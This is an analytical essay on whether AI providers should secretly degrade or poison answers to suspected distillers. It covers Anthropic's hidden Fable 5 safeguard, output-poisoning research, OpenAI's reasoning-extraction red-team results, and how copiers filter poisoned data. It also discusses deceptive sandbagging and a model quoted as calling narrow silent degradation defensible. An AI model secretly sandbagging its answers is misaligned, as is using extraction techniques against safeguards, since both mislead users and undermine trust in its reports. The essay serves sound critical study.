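Cloudflare's maze and output poisoning are both aimed at people who collect training data without permission, but their mistakes have very different effects. Cloudflare adds links to a page without changing the rest of it, so a person it mistakes for a crawler loses nothing, whereas a provider that wrongly suspects Ines changes the answer she needs. Cloudflare also fills the maze with true but irrelevant facts to avoid spreading misinformation, while a poisoned answer may be false. And people have honest reasons to ask Ines's question but not to follow a hidden link, so asking it doesn't prove that she is collecting training data.

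Online games are closer to the AI case because the cheaters are users of the service. The anti-cheat team for the shooting game Call of Duty keeps some cheaters playing after it has caught them, so that it can study their software. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) explains that the team hinders these players in the meantime, for instance by making honest opponents invisible to them. The team also places decoy characters that only flagged players can detect, so a suspect who reacts to one reveals that they are cheating.

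Perhaps the best argument for output poisoning extends one that *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations* (Durst and Taylor, 2023) makes for these decoys. Defenders normally have to learn to recognise cheating, and the makers of cheating software escape by changing how it behaves. Decoys reverse these roles, because the cheat makers have to recognise the decoys while the defenders can keep changing them. Similarly, a distiller would have to check millions of answers for tampering, while the provider could switch methods whenever the distiller caught up.

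But the game's developers have some advantages that AI providers lack. They can watch what a player does in a match, and they say they hinder only accounts they have verified as cheating, though they also use decoys to test suspects. They also say their measures can't affect a fight between two honest players. Because cheaters spoil the match for everyone else, hindering them directly protects other users. Distillation, by contrast, doesn't typically put average users at risk, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

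The deception in the game is also short-lived. According to Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022), a cheater whose bullets do almost no damage eventually realises why, and bans remain the biggest deterrent. The team had issued more than 180,000 bans since its previous update. It later shelved Quicksand, which slowed cheaters down and scrambled their controls. The measure had worked well in testing, but the sight of an enemy moving very slowly could distract honest players.

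### What has to be true

The case for secret countermeasures depends on accurate flags. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of illicit distillation also has harmless uses, which makes detection technically difficult. For example, distillers ask a strong model to grade answers and explain its marks, but so do researchers testing their own systems. Thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts are much better evidence of misuse than one training script, so the case for secrecy is stronger against distillation networks than against people who ask about training pipelines. Yet in June Anthropic announced its fallbacks for distillation and hid its safeguard against helping with frontier development.

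Secret countermeasures also work only if they fool the people they target. Two commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether they would, though neither offered measurements. One expected Chinese laboratories to study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer exactly like a refusal. In that case, only ordinary users, who lack the time and expertise, would stay deceived. The other doubted that someone who had never seen the full model at work could recognize a weakened answer so easily.

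Finally, a countermeasure must harm only its target. The proxy network that Anthropic described also carried requests from unrelated customers, some of whom may not have known that their reseller used false accounts. If a provider poisoned every answer it sent to such a network, those customers would get bad answers too, and the damage would spread to any software or advice they passed on to others.

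## The case for always telling the user

Most critics of Anthropic's hidden safeguard agreed that the company should have told users when it weakened an answer. They disagreed on whether it should restrict help with AI research at all, so the visible fallback that replaced the safeguard satisfied only some of them.

### What the critics wanted

Zvi Mowshowitz objected only to the secrecy of Anthropic's safeguard. He thinks the company is entitled to keep its best model from helping rivals build theirs, whether its motive is safety or competition. He was concerned about the effect on everyone else, because "you can't have people nervous to talk to your model". Once Anthropic made the safeguard visible, he considered the matter mostly settled.

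Nathan Lambert's position is less clear. In Interconnects he called the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology "intellectually consistent" and asked why AI research didn't get one too, which suggests that he might have accepted an open restriction. But he also described the hidden restriction as a market entrenchment tactic, and a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him as "categorically misaligned AI". His long-term remedy is open models that people can run and modify themselves.

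Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. He still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction after it became visible.

In a thread that Willison reproduces, Jeremy Howard argued that a laboratory that wants to slow AI's improvement of itself should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. "By definition", he wrote, the frontier would then not advance. That doesn't follow, because the other laboratories could use the model to overtake the leader. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and his main objection, that Anthropic kept for itself a tool it considered too risky to share with competitors, holds despite the mistake. A notice on each restricted request would not address that objection, which has little to do with secrecy.

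In the post that Goldman quotes, Dean Ball described what others would now find easier to believe about AI companies' motives, rather than accusing the companies himself. Anthropic's later explanations may not have helped its credibility. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. That is a good reason to restrict a chip designer in a hostile state, but it doesn't apply to Lambert or Ines.

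The arguments against secrecy don't depend on who is right about the restriction. They apply even if Anthropic had every right to refuse.

### How a true answer can deceive

The weakened reply that Ines might get, which suggests smaller batches and a software update, contains nothing false. She still comes away believing, wrongly, that this is the best help Fable 5 can give her, and the provider has arranged for her to believe it. People would call a mechanic dishonest if he found the fault in a car, kept quiet about it and recommended an oil change.

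If a provider weakens an answer only when Ines asks her question, the reviews she can read before she pays describe a product she doesn't receive. A defender can reply that nobody promised her the best possible answer. Models give poor answers all the time, and Mowshowitz himself reminded the angrier critics that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance to keep its models away from sex and violence. But companies mostly do this through training, which gives everybody the same product, so reviewers can measure its limits and Ines can read about them before she pays.

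This argument doesn't require providers to tell users about every change. When a provider tests a new text watermark on some users and expects the answers to be just as good, those users don't believe anything false about the help they are getting. The argument also doesn't settle what a provider owes someone with a thousand accounts under false names, since most people accept some deception of cheats. But a provider that deceives suspected cheats will also deceive the innocent people it suspects by mistake.

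### What users and providers lose

A user who learns of a restriction can do something about it. Ines could appeal and prove she is a student, rewrite her question so it no longer looks like frontier work, or take it to another company's model. If she isn't told, she has no reason to try any of these. She may even keep paying extra for the stronger model because she thinks the poor answer was bad luck.

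A provider that doesn't tell users also loses information. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* attributes much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers to complaints from users whose harmless requests had triggered them. Staff could partly replace those complaints by reviewing a sample of flagged requests, but a reviewer who sees only a script written to run on sixteen processors can't tell whether a student or a competitor sent it.

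The post also warns that a provider could expand a hidden safeguard without telling users. If Anthropic had extended this one from frontier models to all model training, some users might have noticed worse answers, but they could not have told whether the safeguard had expanded or the model had got worse.

### Research with a weakened model

Hidden changes can spoil research done with the model. According to the same post, nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code). Much of this work involves training models, for example to test whether safer training data produces a safer model. If a hidden change makes the agent write slightly worse training code, the experiment may fail for that reason alone, and the researchers may abandon a good idea.

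The safeguard lasted only a few days, so it probably spoiled few results. Its more immediate effect was to discourage people from using Fable 5. The post reports that safety researchers became very hesitant to use the model when they were unsure whether the safeguard covered their projects. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from the first day, but Anthropic presumably wanted to help these researchers with their work.

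Outside evaluation is even more exposed, because an evaluator may be trying to measure the very ability that the provider is suppressing. Take an invented test of 200 programming tasks, 40 of which involve distributed training. If the full model solves 80% of each kind and the weakened one solves 50%, an evaluator who doesn't know about the safeguard will report 148 solved tasks, or 74%. On the 40 tasks that say most about how far AI can speed up AI research, the result will be 30 points too low. With a visible fallback, the evaluator could report 80% on 160 tasks and add that another model had answered the rest. Lambert attached a similar caveat to Fable 5's published scores, since the public would sometimes get Opus 4.8 instead. (A provider could exempt the evaluators it recognises, which creates a different problem.)

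Even a late notice helps. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in two settings and, unintentionally, in a third, called Extended. It reversed the unintended reduction on 4 February and published the dates in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Researchers who tested the Extended setting between those dates know which results to repeat. Dates are less useful for a safeguard that affects only some requests, because they don't show which answers it changed.

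### Why every bad answer becomes suspect

Once a provider admits to secretly weakening some answers, customers may suspect it whenever they get a bad answer, though for most of them the suspicion is unfounded. Suppose, as before, that a model normally fails 20% of tasks and that the safeguard raises this to 30%. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, only about one failure in 2,200 comes from the weakened model. But for a customer who builds training infrastructure and has 30% of their requests flagged, 39% of failures come from the weakened model. A customer who can't see the flags doesn't know which figure applies to them.

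Mowshowitz thought this worry would do more harm than the safeguard prevented. If people came to worry about 3% of queries, and 10% or even half of all organisations shared the worry, he would rather have a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests, ten times the share Anthropic planned to weaken secretly. His figures for how widespread the worry would be are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many customers changed their habits. His comparison is still the right one, because Anthropic's estimate covered only the requests it would alter, not the users who would wonder whether theirs had been altered.

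A provider could avoid this suspicion by never admitting anything, so a company that cared only about its reputation might conclude from what happened in June that it should keep quiet. That possibility also harms customers of honest companies, since no company can easily prove that it isn't hiding something.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a provider could also use the same methods to make a model less honest on sensitive questions, or to treat one political party's supporters differently. Governments could pressure companies to do so, as they have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought presents these as possibilities and cites no case of an AI company doing any of them. The methods would exist without the Fable 5 safeguard, but a company that already runs such a system will find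 it harder to tell a government that it can't comply.

### Rules for the model and rules for the company

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules forbid almost exactly what the safeguard did. Anthropic trains Claude towards a document it calls a constitution. Forethought quotes the constitution's passage on sandbagging, which means deliberately holding back while appearing to try. Under that passage, Claude should help users "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". So Claude may do part of a task, or none of it, as long as it doesn't present the result as its best effort. Forethought thinks the safeguard plausibly steered Claude in the opposite direction.

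OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to say so when they cannot fulfil an instruction, then either carry out the rest or refuse. In one example, a user asks for the full text of a book, and the model apologises, explains that it can't provide it and offers a summary. In another, a pupil demands the solution to an algebra problem from a model that a business has set up as a tutor, and gets a hint instead. The tutor doesn't explain its instructions, but the pupil can see that a hint is not a solution, whereas Ines would have no such clue.

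According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec in August 2026, and in October it reorganised the whole document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

These rules apply to models, though, and Anthropic itself decided to weaken the answers. The best reply for a provider is in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the Fable 5 episode. The Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. Similarly, a bank can forbid its clerks to mislead customers while its fraud department quietly delays a suspicious transfer.

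How well this reply works depends partly on the method. If a provider uses a steering vector or an adapter to make the model worse at a task, the altered model may be performing as well as it can, and any sandbagging is the company's. If the provider instead adds text to the prompt instructing the model to hold back, Claude has to disobey either that text or the constitution, and if it obeys the text, Claude itself is deceiving the user. Anthropic did not specify the added text when it described the safeguard.

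Even where the reply works, it shows only that the company has followed the wording of its rule. Users value the rule because it helps them judge how far to rely on an answer, and Ines's answer is equally unreliable whichever part of the system weakened it. OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Spec support this reading. OpenAI wants people to see why AI treats them as it does, and it argues that a public target helps them tell a bug from a feature. The Spec can't serve either purpose if another layer may secretly undo what it describes.

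OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. In the October 2025 Spec, it also commits to being transparent when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour in those products. It makes no such commitment for the API, and it notes that developers may not know it has inserted a system message. Under that version, Ines had a stronger promise when she typed her question into ChatGPT than when her own software sent it through the API.

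Forethought wants companies to close this gap by declaring that the rules for the model apply equally to any system built around it, or by publishing a separate "system spec". It also proposes that they pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a breach could then reasonably blow the whistle. Forethought admits that such promises give rather weak protection and wants independent verification to follow.

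A pledge against undisclosed interventions, taken literally, would have permitted the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it. Forethought therefore added that companies must announce such interventions prominently, rather than in an obscure section of a system card.

### Whether a public announcement is enough

Perhaps a prominent announcement would be enough, in which case Anthropic's only mistake was to put the notice in the wrong place. A company that tells everyone it will weaken some answers, without saying which, has arguably deceived nobody. Drug trials are a respectable precedent, since patients agree that they may receive a placebo and their doctors don't tell them whether they did.

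Policy-level notice is worth having even when it does little for the individual user. In its system card, Anthropic named the subject, gave examples, listed possible methods, estimated how often it would intervene and stated that users would not see it happen. A company building a pretraining pipeline could have read this and chosen another model. The notice also made it possible for critics to object publicly, and they got the policy changed within two days.

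The passage in the launch post did very little for Ines. Even if she had found it, she would not have known whether sixteen processors counted as frontier work. To be safe, she would have had to stop using Fable 5 for anything that resembled model training, although Anthropic might never have interfered with her requests. If she got a disappointing answer, she would have had no way to check whether interference was the cause. Moving the passage to the top of the post would only have saved her the search.

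A fair version would also need the drug trial's other safeguards. Patients sign a form that explains the placebo, they can decline and receive ordinary treatment, and doctors can look up what a patient has been taking if something goes wrong. Fable 5's users agreed to nothing so specific, and nobody offered to check which treatment they had received.

Some arrangements fall between a general announcement and a notice on every request. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT passes sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different model, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. A provider could also delay the notice, say by 30 days. Ines would still lose her week, but she could later check the affected answers. An attacker would have to wait a month to learn whether a new wording had worked.

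Another possibility is to notify only verified users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* includes part of a conversation in which Fable 5 called refusal honest and silent degradation "considerably more uncomfortable", but described a narrow, rarely triggered and publicly disclosed version of silent degradation as "defensible". It also suggested independent audits and request-level notice for verified legitimate users. The model had first read news articles about the controversy, so its opinion adds little weight to either side, but the suggestion about verified users is worth considering. Ines could show her student card and get notices, while anonymous accounts would get none. Verification is the weak point. Anthropic says fraudsters already favour educational accounts, and a distiller who obtained one could use its notices to learn what triggers the classifier on every other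 account.

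## Does secrecy make the defence work better?

When a provider refuses a distiller's request, the distiller gets one fewer answer. A poisoned answer can do more harm, but only if the distiller trains on it. A distiller who knew which answers the provider had altered would delete them and be no worse off than after a refusal. Output poisoning therefore needs some secrecy to do more harm than refusal. Researchers have partly measured how much secrecy helps.

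In most of their experiments, the researchers alter the answers of one model, the teacher, which stands in for the provider's model. They then train a second model, the student, on the altered answers and measure how much less it learns than a student trained on unaltered ones.

### False probabilities

The first methods protected classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories and return a probability for each. Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that people who copy a classifier tend to send it large numbers of odd inputs, presumably because they lack the photographs its real customers have. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), they proposed giving false answers to odd inputs and true answers to the rest. A detector judges how odd each input is, a second model supplies misleading predictions, and the provider blends the two:

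answer = (1 − α) f(x) + α f′(x)

In the formula, x is the input, f(x) is the true prediction, f′(x) is the misleading one, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the input looks less like normal use. Suppose the true prediction for a photograph is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox, and the misleading one is 5% cat, 15% dog and 80% fox. If the photograph looks ordinary and α is 0.1, the customer sees 63.5% cat. If it looks odd and α is 0.9, the customer sees 73% fox, and anyone using that answer to train a copy of the model is training it on false information.

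The defence harms most customers very little and adds little computing. However, honest customers who send unusual photographs also get the wrong answers meant for copiers. Secrecy about the method probably mattered, because a copier who knew how it worked could avoid much of the damage by sending less unusual photographs.

Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy and others published in 2020, alters answers for everyone. Each training example pushes the student in some direction, and the provider looks for a false answer that turns this push as far off course as possible while staying close to the true answer:

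choose ỹ to maximise the angle between d(ỹ) and d(y), with ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ε

The true answer is y and the altered one is ỹ. Training on y would push the student, which is the copier's model, in the direction d(y), and ε is the largest change the provider allows. The provider doesn't have the student, so it calculates the directions on a stand-in model.

In a simplified example, the push is the difference between the answer the student receives and its current guess. The student guesses 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% fox, and the true answer is 60%, 30% and 10%, so the push should be +20, 0 and −20. The provider instead sends 50%, 10% and 40%, which gives a push of +10, −20 and +10. This is at right angles to the correct push (20 × 10 + 0 × (−20) + (−20) × 10 = 0), so the altered answer teaches the student nothing useful, although it still ranks "cat" first.

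In this example, an honest customer who needs only the top category is unaffected, but one who relies on the probabilities gets inaccurate ones. Larger changes can make the top category wrong too, and *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a later paper on protecting classifiers, lists reduced accuracy for honest users as the method's drawback. It also points out that a related defence, which always keeps the top category correct, is weak because a copier can train on that category alone and ignore the altered probabilities.

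### Reasoning that teaches badly

Many providers of language models no longer return word probabilities, partly because people can use them to copy a model. Researchers have turned to the text itself, especially reasoning traces, which a model writes out before its final answer. Traces are valuable to someone training a copy because they show how to break a problem into steps.

Savani and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The provider makes the teacher choose words that would help a student less, or even harm it, while keeping them plausible for the teacher. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, express the principle as

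new probability ∝ p × e^(−λv)

where p is the original probability of a continuation, v estimates how much training on it would help the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The sign ∝ means that the provider then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If λ is 0, nothing changes. The exact rule covers whole answers, and in practice the software approximates it one word at a time.

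Suppose the teacher is choosing among three possible next words, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and v values of 1, 0 and −1, respectively. If λ is 0.5, the probabilities become about 44%, 36% and 20%. The teacher still picks the most helpful word most often, but it picks the harmful one twice as often as before. These shifts accumulate over a trace of several hundred words.

As published, the method changes the answers to every query. A provider could instead set λ to 0 for customers it trusts and raise it for accounts it suspects, which would be covert differential treatment. The experiments described below poison all the answers a copier collects, so they don't test this selective version.

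Another method, Defensive Output Generation (2025), fine-tunes the teacher to write text that is hard to learn from, which affects everyone who uses that model. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), Ding and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and rewrite its finished traces. They report that this doesn't reduce the teacher's ability to answer correctly and that it works against students with up to 32 billion weights. Allouah and colleagues offer an alternative to antidistillation sampling that takes less computation. They blend the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small model, which makes the text less informative wherever the teacher has much more knowledge than a student would.

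### What honest users pay

Savani and colleagues say their method preserves the teacher's practical usefulness, but Allouah and colleagues later got less favourable results. They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the time the teacher took compared with no defence.

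| Problems | Defence | Teacher | Student trained on all answers alike | Student trained mostly on the useful answers | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Blend with a small model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
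| MATH | Blend with a small model | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 percentage points and nearly tripled the time it needed. Honest users would be subject to both effects on every question. On MATH, the teacher's accuracy fell by less than a point, but it took almost four times as long. The provider would notice the added computing costs even if its customers didn't notice the delay.

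Stronger settings reduce the teacher's accuracy more. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, estimate the trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, used three settings that lowered the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%, and judged that even the mildest would probably be too damaging for a provider to deploy.

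Accuracy also doesn't measure how readable the traces are. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman et al., 2026) found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense words and endless loops, while Defensive Output Generation jumped between topics. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) reported traces that switched to another language halfway through an English question, even though the final answer was correct. A correct answer would be little help to Ines if she were reading the trace to learn why her training job stalls.

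These oddities also undermine the secrecy. A distiller who opens a few traces and finds them repeating one word will work out that something is wrong, even if the provider never mentions its defence. Hartman and colleagues therefore designed a method that is harder to detect. It targets the few sentences on which the rest of a trace depends most, and students trained on the result still learned less. The method in the October paper likewise aims to produce fluent reasoning that is poor training material. As such methods improve, both distillers and Ines will find it harder to spot altered answers.

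### Copiers who take precautions

In the table, antidistillation sampling has a large effect only against a copier who gives all answers equal weight in training. That copier's student drops from 57% to 34% on GSM8K, a loss of 23 points. If the copier gives more weight to the answers that help its student most, the student scores 52%, a loss of 5 points. Allouah and colleagues reproduce one low-value trace that a copier can ignore without loss. It begins with the speed of a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" line after line.

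The copier doesn't need to know which defence the provider uses, or whether there is one. It measures how much each answer helps on problems it chooses, and poisoned answers tend to score badly. Allouah and colleagues consider their result a lower bound on what copiers could recover, because their copier sent no new requests and rewrote nothing.

Libon and colleagues got similar results with cruder precautions. Removing repetitive passages recovered much of the loss. When the copier could also retry after a wrong answer, with twice as many requests as prompts, it recovered nearly all of it at the three mildest of the five settings. A small feature of some providers' interfaces, which Anthropic has removed from its recent models, made even the stronger settings nearly useless.

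They also argue that poisoning makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest users have to repeat their questions. A provider that allows this can hardly deny the same number of attempts to a copier it hasn't identified. At the stronger settings, that number was enough for the copier to recover almost completely. The argument loses its force if a provider poisons only suspects, because honest users then have no reason to ask twice unless they are wrongly suspected.

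Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether the harm from poisoning lasts through later training. Developers commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The researchers poisoned a small student model's training data at each of their three settings, then trained the resulting students with reinforcement learning. The students with mild and moderate poisoning almost caught up with the unpoisoned one. Only the strongest poisoning did lasting harm, and at that setting the teacher had also become very bad at mathematics.

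Reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model, so it repairs the damage whether or not the copier knows about it. These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. The damage may last longer in work such as writing or legal analysis, where nobody can mark millions of attempts automatically.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

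The two companies have also announced measures that withhold some data from the copier rather than spoil it. Both protect the model's full reasoning, which customers normally see only as a summary.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites "early evidence" suggesting that distillers harvest around 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that this figure measures reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before.

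According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), Anthropic's safeguards against distillation restrict access to Claude's reasoning, block attempts to extract it, and make it harder to probe repeatedly through proxy networks. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. It compared the system's strength to that of its safeguards against bioweapons and estimated the false positive rate at below 0.1%.

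A fall of this size would be a considerable success, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million tokens a day and Anthropic detected all of them. If it now detects 5 million, while distillers take another 20 million by a route it hasn't found, it will report a fall of 95% when the true fall is 75%. The figure also combines the effect of the new restrictions with any effect of the bans. It covers only reasoning, and distillers can also train on ordinary answers.

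A distiller could still do a lot with 1% of the data, so a 99% cut doesn't mean that the copied model is 99% worse. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier project, O1 Journey, in which tens of thousands of reasoning traces were enough to take a base model past o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. One percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February would still be about 130,000. The comparison is rough, because many of those exchanges would have contained no full reasoning and today's models are much harder to match than o1-preview. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's figure how much a distiller could do with the remaining data.

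OpenAI's measures followed a specific campaign. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, explained that somebody had been manipulating the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning since early July. The operators hadn't broken any encryption or entered a database. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, described OpenAI's response, which combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and enforcement.

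*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains two of the safeguards. A classifier now checks for leaked reasoning in the text that models pass to outside tools, such as search engines or programs that run code. OpenAI's API also ties the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a user edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, so the user can't move that reasoning into a new context and ask the model to reveal it.

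OpenAI's own red team, which attacks systems to test them, extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are averages over in-house tests, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

In a thousand such attempts, an attacker would previously have succeeded 540 times and would now succeed twice. A distiller who could make a million attempts would still get about 2,000 pieces of reasoning, though a million attempts are much easier to notice than a thousand. The two results come from different models as well as different safeguards, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model's training. The test also covers only attacks that OpenAI's staff thought of before publication. It doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold against people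 who have since read about them, which would be direct evidence of how much disclosure weakens them.

This protection also disadvantages honest users. O’Shei objects that customers are charged for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent goes wrong. A developer who edits an earlier message for innocent reasons also loses the model's previous reasoning. But the rule applies to everyone, OpenAI has published it, and developers can plan around it.

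Protecting the exact reasoning helps only if a distiller can't do just as well with the summary. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained students on programming and defensive security tasks, and that those given exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, had a weak model expand summaries into full traces and trained students on these. Before reinforcement learning, these students did worse than students trained on the real traces, but afterwards there was essentially no difference, including for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

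Both results can be true, because the experiments differed in their subjects and in the amount of further training. OpenAI's students also learned from the summaries themselves, while those of Javaheri and colleagues learned from reconstructions and had only 3 billion weights. Still, the result from Javaheri and colleagues is a reason not to read 0.2% as the share of a model's abilities that a distiller can copy. The red team was trying to get the exact reasoning, but a distiller may need only the gist.

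### What secrecy adds

A provider can hide from a distiller that it poisons answers, how it does so, and which answers it has altered. Google and Anthropic revealed the first of these in their February 2026 announcements. Such facts can also come out by accident. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's API had been silently adding fake tools to what its model read in Claude Code.

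The results from Allouah and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much that first secret helps the provider. On GSM8K, favouring the useful answers lowered the copier's score by about half a percentage point when the data was clean and raised it by about 17 points when the provider had used antidistillation sampling. On those figures, and ignoring the extra computing, a copier should take the precaution if it thinks the chance of poisoning is more than about 3%. Any distiller who had read either announcement should have put the chance higher than that. So hiding the defence entirely might deprive a careless copier of up to 17 points, but make almost no difference to one that routinely takes precautions.

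Secrecy about which answers are altered stops a copier from simply deleting them. This may be less valuable than it seems, because experiments suggest that a copier often does better by keeping them. In the original tests of antidistillation sampling, the stronger settings did leave the student worse at mathematics than if it had never seen the teacher's answers, so poisoning did more harm than a refusal would have. But Libon and colleagues found that once the copier removed repetitive passages, the student did better than one that had learned nothing from the teacher, at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on mildly or moderately poisoned data also beat a student that had skipped distillation.

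A distiller who takes basic care would rather have the poisoned answers than none. Once a provider has identified a request as distillation, refusing it would hurt the distiller more and deceive nobody. These experiments are strong evidence against the methods tested, but weaker evidence against newer methods such as Hartman and colleagues', which leave fewer obvious traces to clean up and which nobody in these studies has attacked as hard.

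The experiments also do not test the main argument against refusals, which is that they show attackers what triggers the classifier. Each student is trained on a fixed set of prompts with a teacher that poisons every answer, so there is no classifier to evade and nothing to learn from a notice. A real distiller who meets a refusal may be collecting clean answers again within a week, but might go on collecting poisoned answers for months. Secrecy could then help a great deal, even if each poisoned answer did slightly less harm than a refusal. If the distiller noticed the poor results within days, secrecy would help very little.

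The disclosed defences don't settle this question either. Anthropic and OpenAI report large improvements from defences they disclosed, which shows that a provider can make progress without hiding everything. But they measured how much reasoning distillers obtained, while the poisoning experiments measured how well student models learned, so comparing the results can't show which approach protects a model better. Both companies have also kept some details secret.

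None of these papers or company posts tests the same defence with and without notice. Such a test would need several teams of distillers with equal budgets, and a provider that flags some of their requests. On flagged requests, one team would get altered answers with no warning. A second would get the same altered answers, but would have been told in general terms that the provider sometimes alters them. A third would get refusals. For a few months, all the teams could change their accounts, prompts and training methods. The researchers would then compare the resulting student models and the number of honest users who got worse answers. Companies with their own red teams could run this test on an older model without involving customers.

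Silent degradation of the kind Anthropic built into Fable 5 would need a separate test, because its success depended on how much time a rival's engineers lost. Reinforcement learning can't repair a badly designed training pipeline, so the results on poisoning may understate what secrecy achieves in this case. But engineers also test advice before they rely on it, and Anthropic has published no estimate of how long its weakened answers would have delayed anyone.

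## Who is hit by mistake, and can they tell?

A classifier can make very few mistakes and still flag mostly innocent people, because the people it is looking for are so rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 0.03% of the requests a provider receives are illegitimate. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

- 300 are illegitimate, and the classifier flags 270 of them.
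- 999,700 are legitimate, and the classifier flags about 1,000 of them.
- The classifier therefore flags about 1,270 requests in total, and 270 ÷ 1,270 is about 21%.

Of the flagged requests, 79% are legitimate. The provider could still truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.1%, because that rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Ines would care more about the 79%, because the provider has flagged her request.

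Catching more of the illegitimate requests hardly helps. Even if a classifier caught all 300, only 23% of its flags would be correct. For half of the original classifier's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.027%. The same classifier does much better where misuse is common. If 10% of the requests from a suspicious network of accounts are illegitimate, about 99% of its flags on those requests are correct.

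Some users also get more false positives than others. Suppose 1% of legitimate requests are about training models, and all the mistakes happen there. The classifier then flags about 10% of those requests. If Ines sends twenty of them, she has an 88% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the mistakes are independent. A user who never asks about training models would get none.

### What providers publish about their mistakes

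Providers publish few figures on false positives, and some figures that look like false positive rates measure something else. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the visible safeguards left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. This implies a trigger rate below 5%, which counts correct and mistaken flags together. If misuse is rare, most of the triggers must be mistakes or borderline cases. For example, if the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and 0.1% of sessions involved real misuse, at least 97.5% of the affected sessions would be legitimate.

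Anthropic's June forecast of 0.03% for its hidden safeguard was also a trigger rate, but it does put an upper limit on mistakes. If the forecast is right, the safeguard wrongly alters at most 300 requests in a million.

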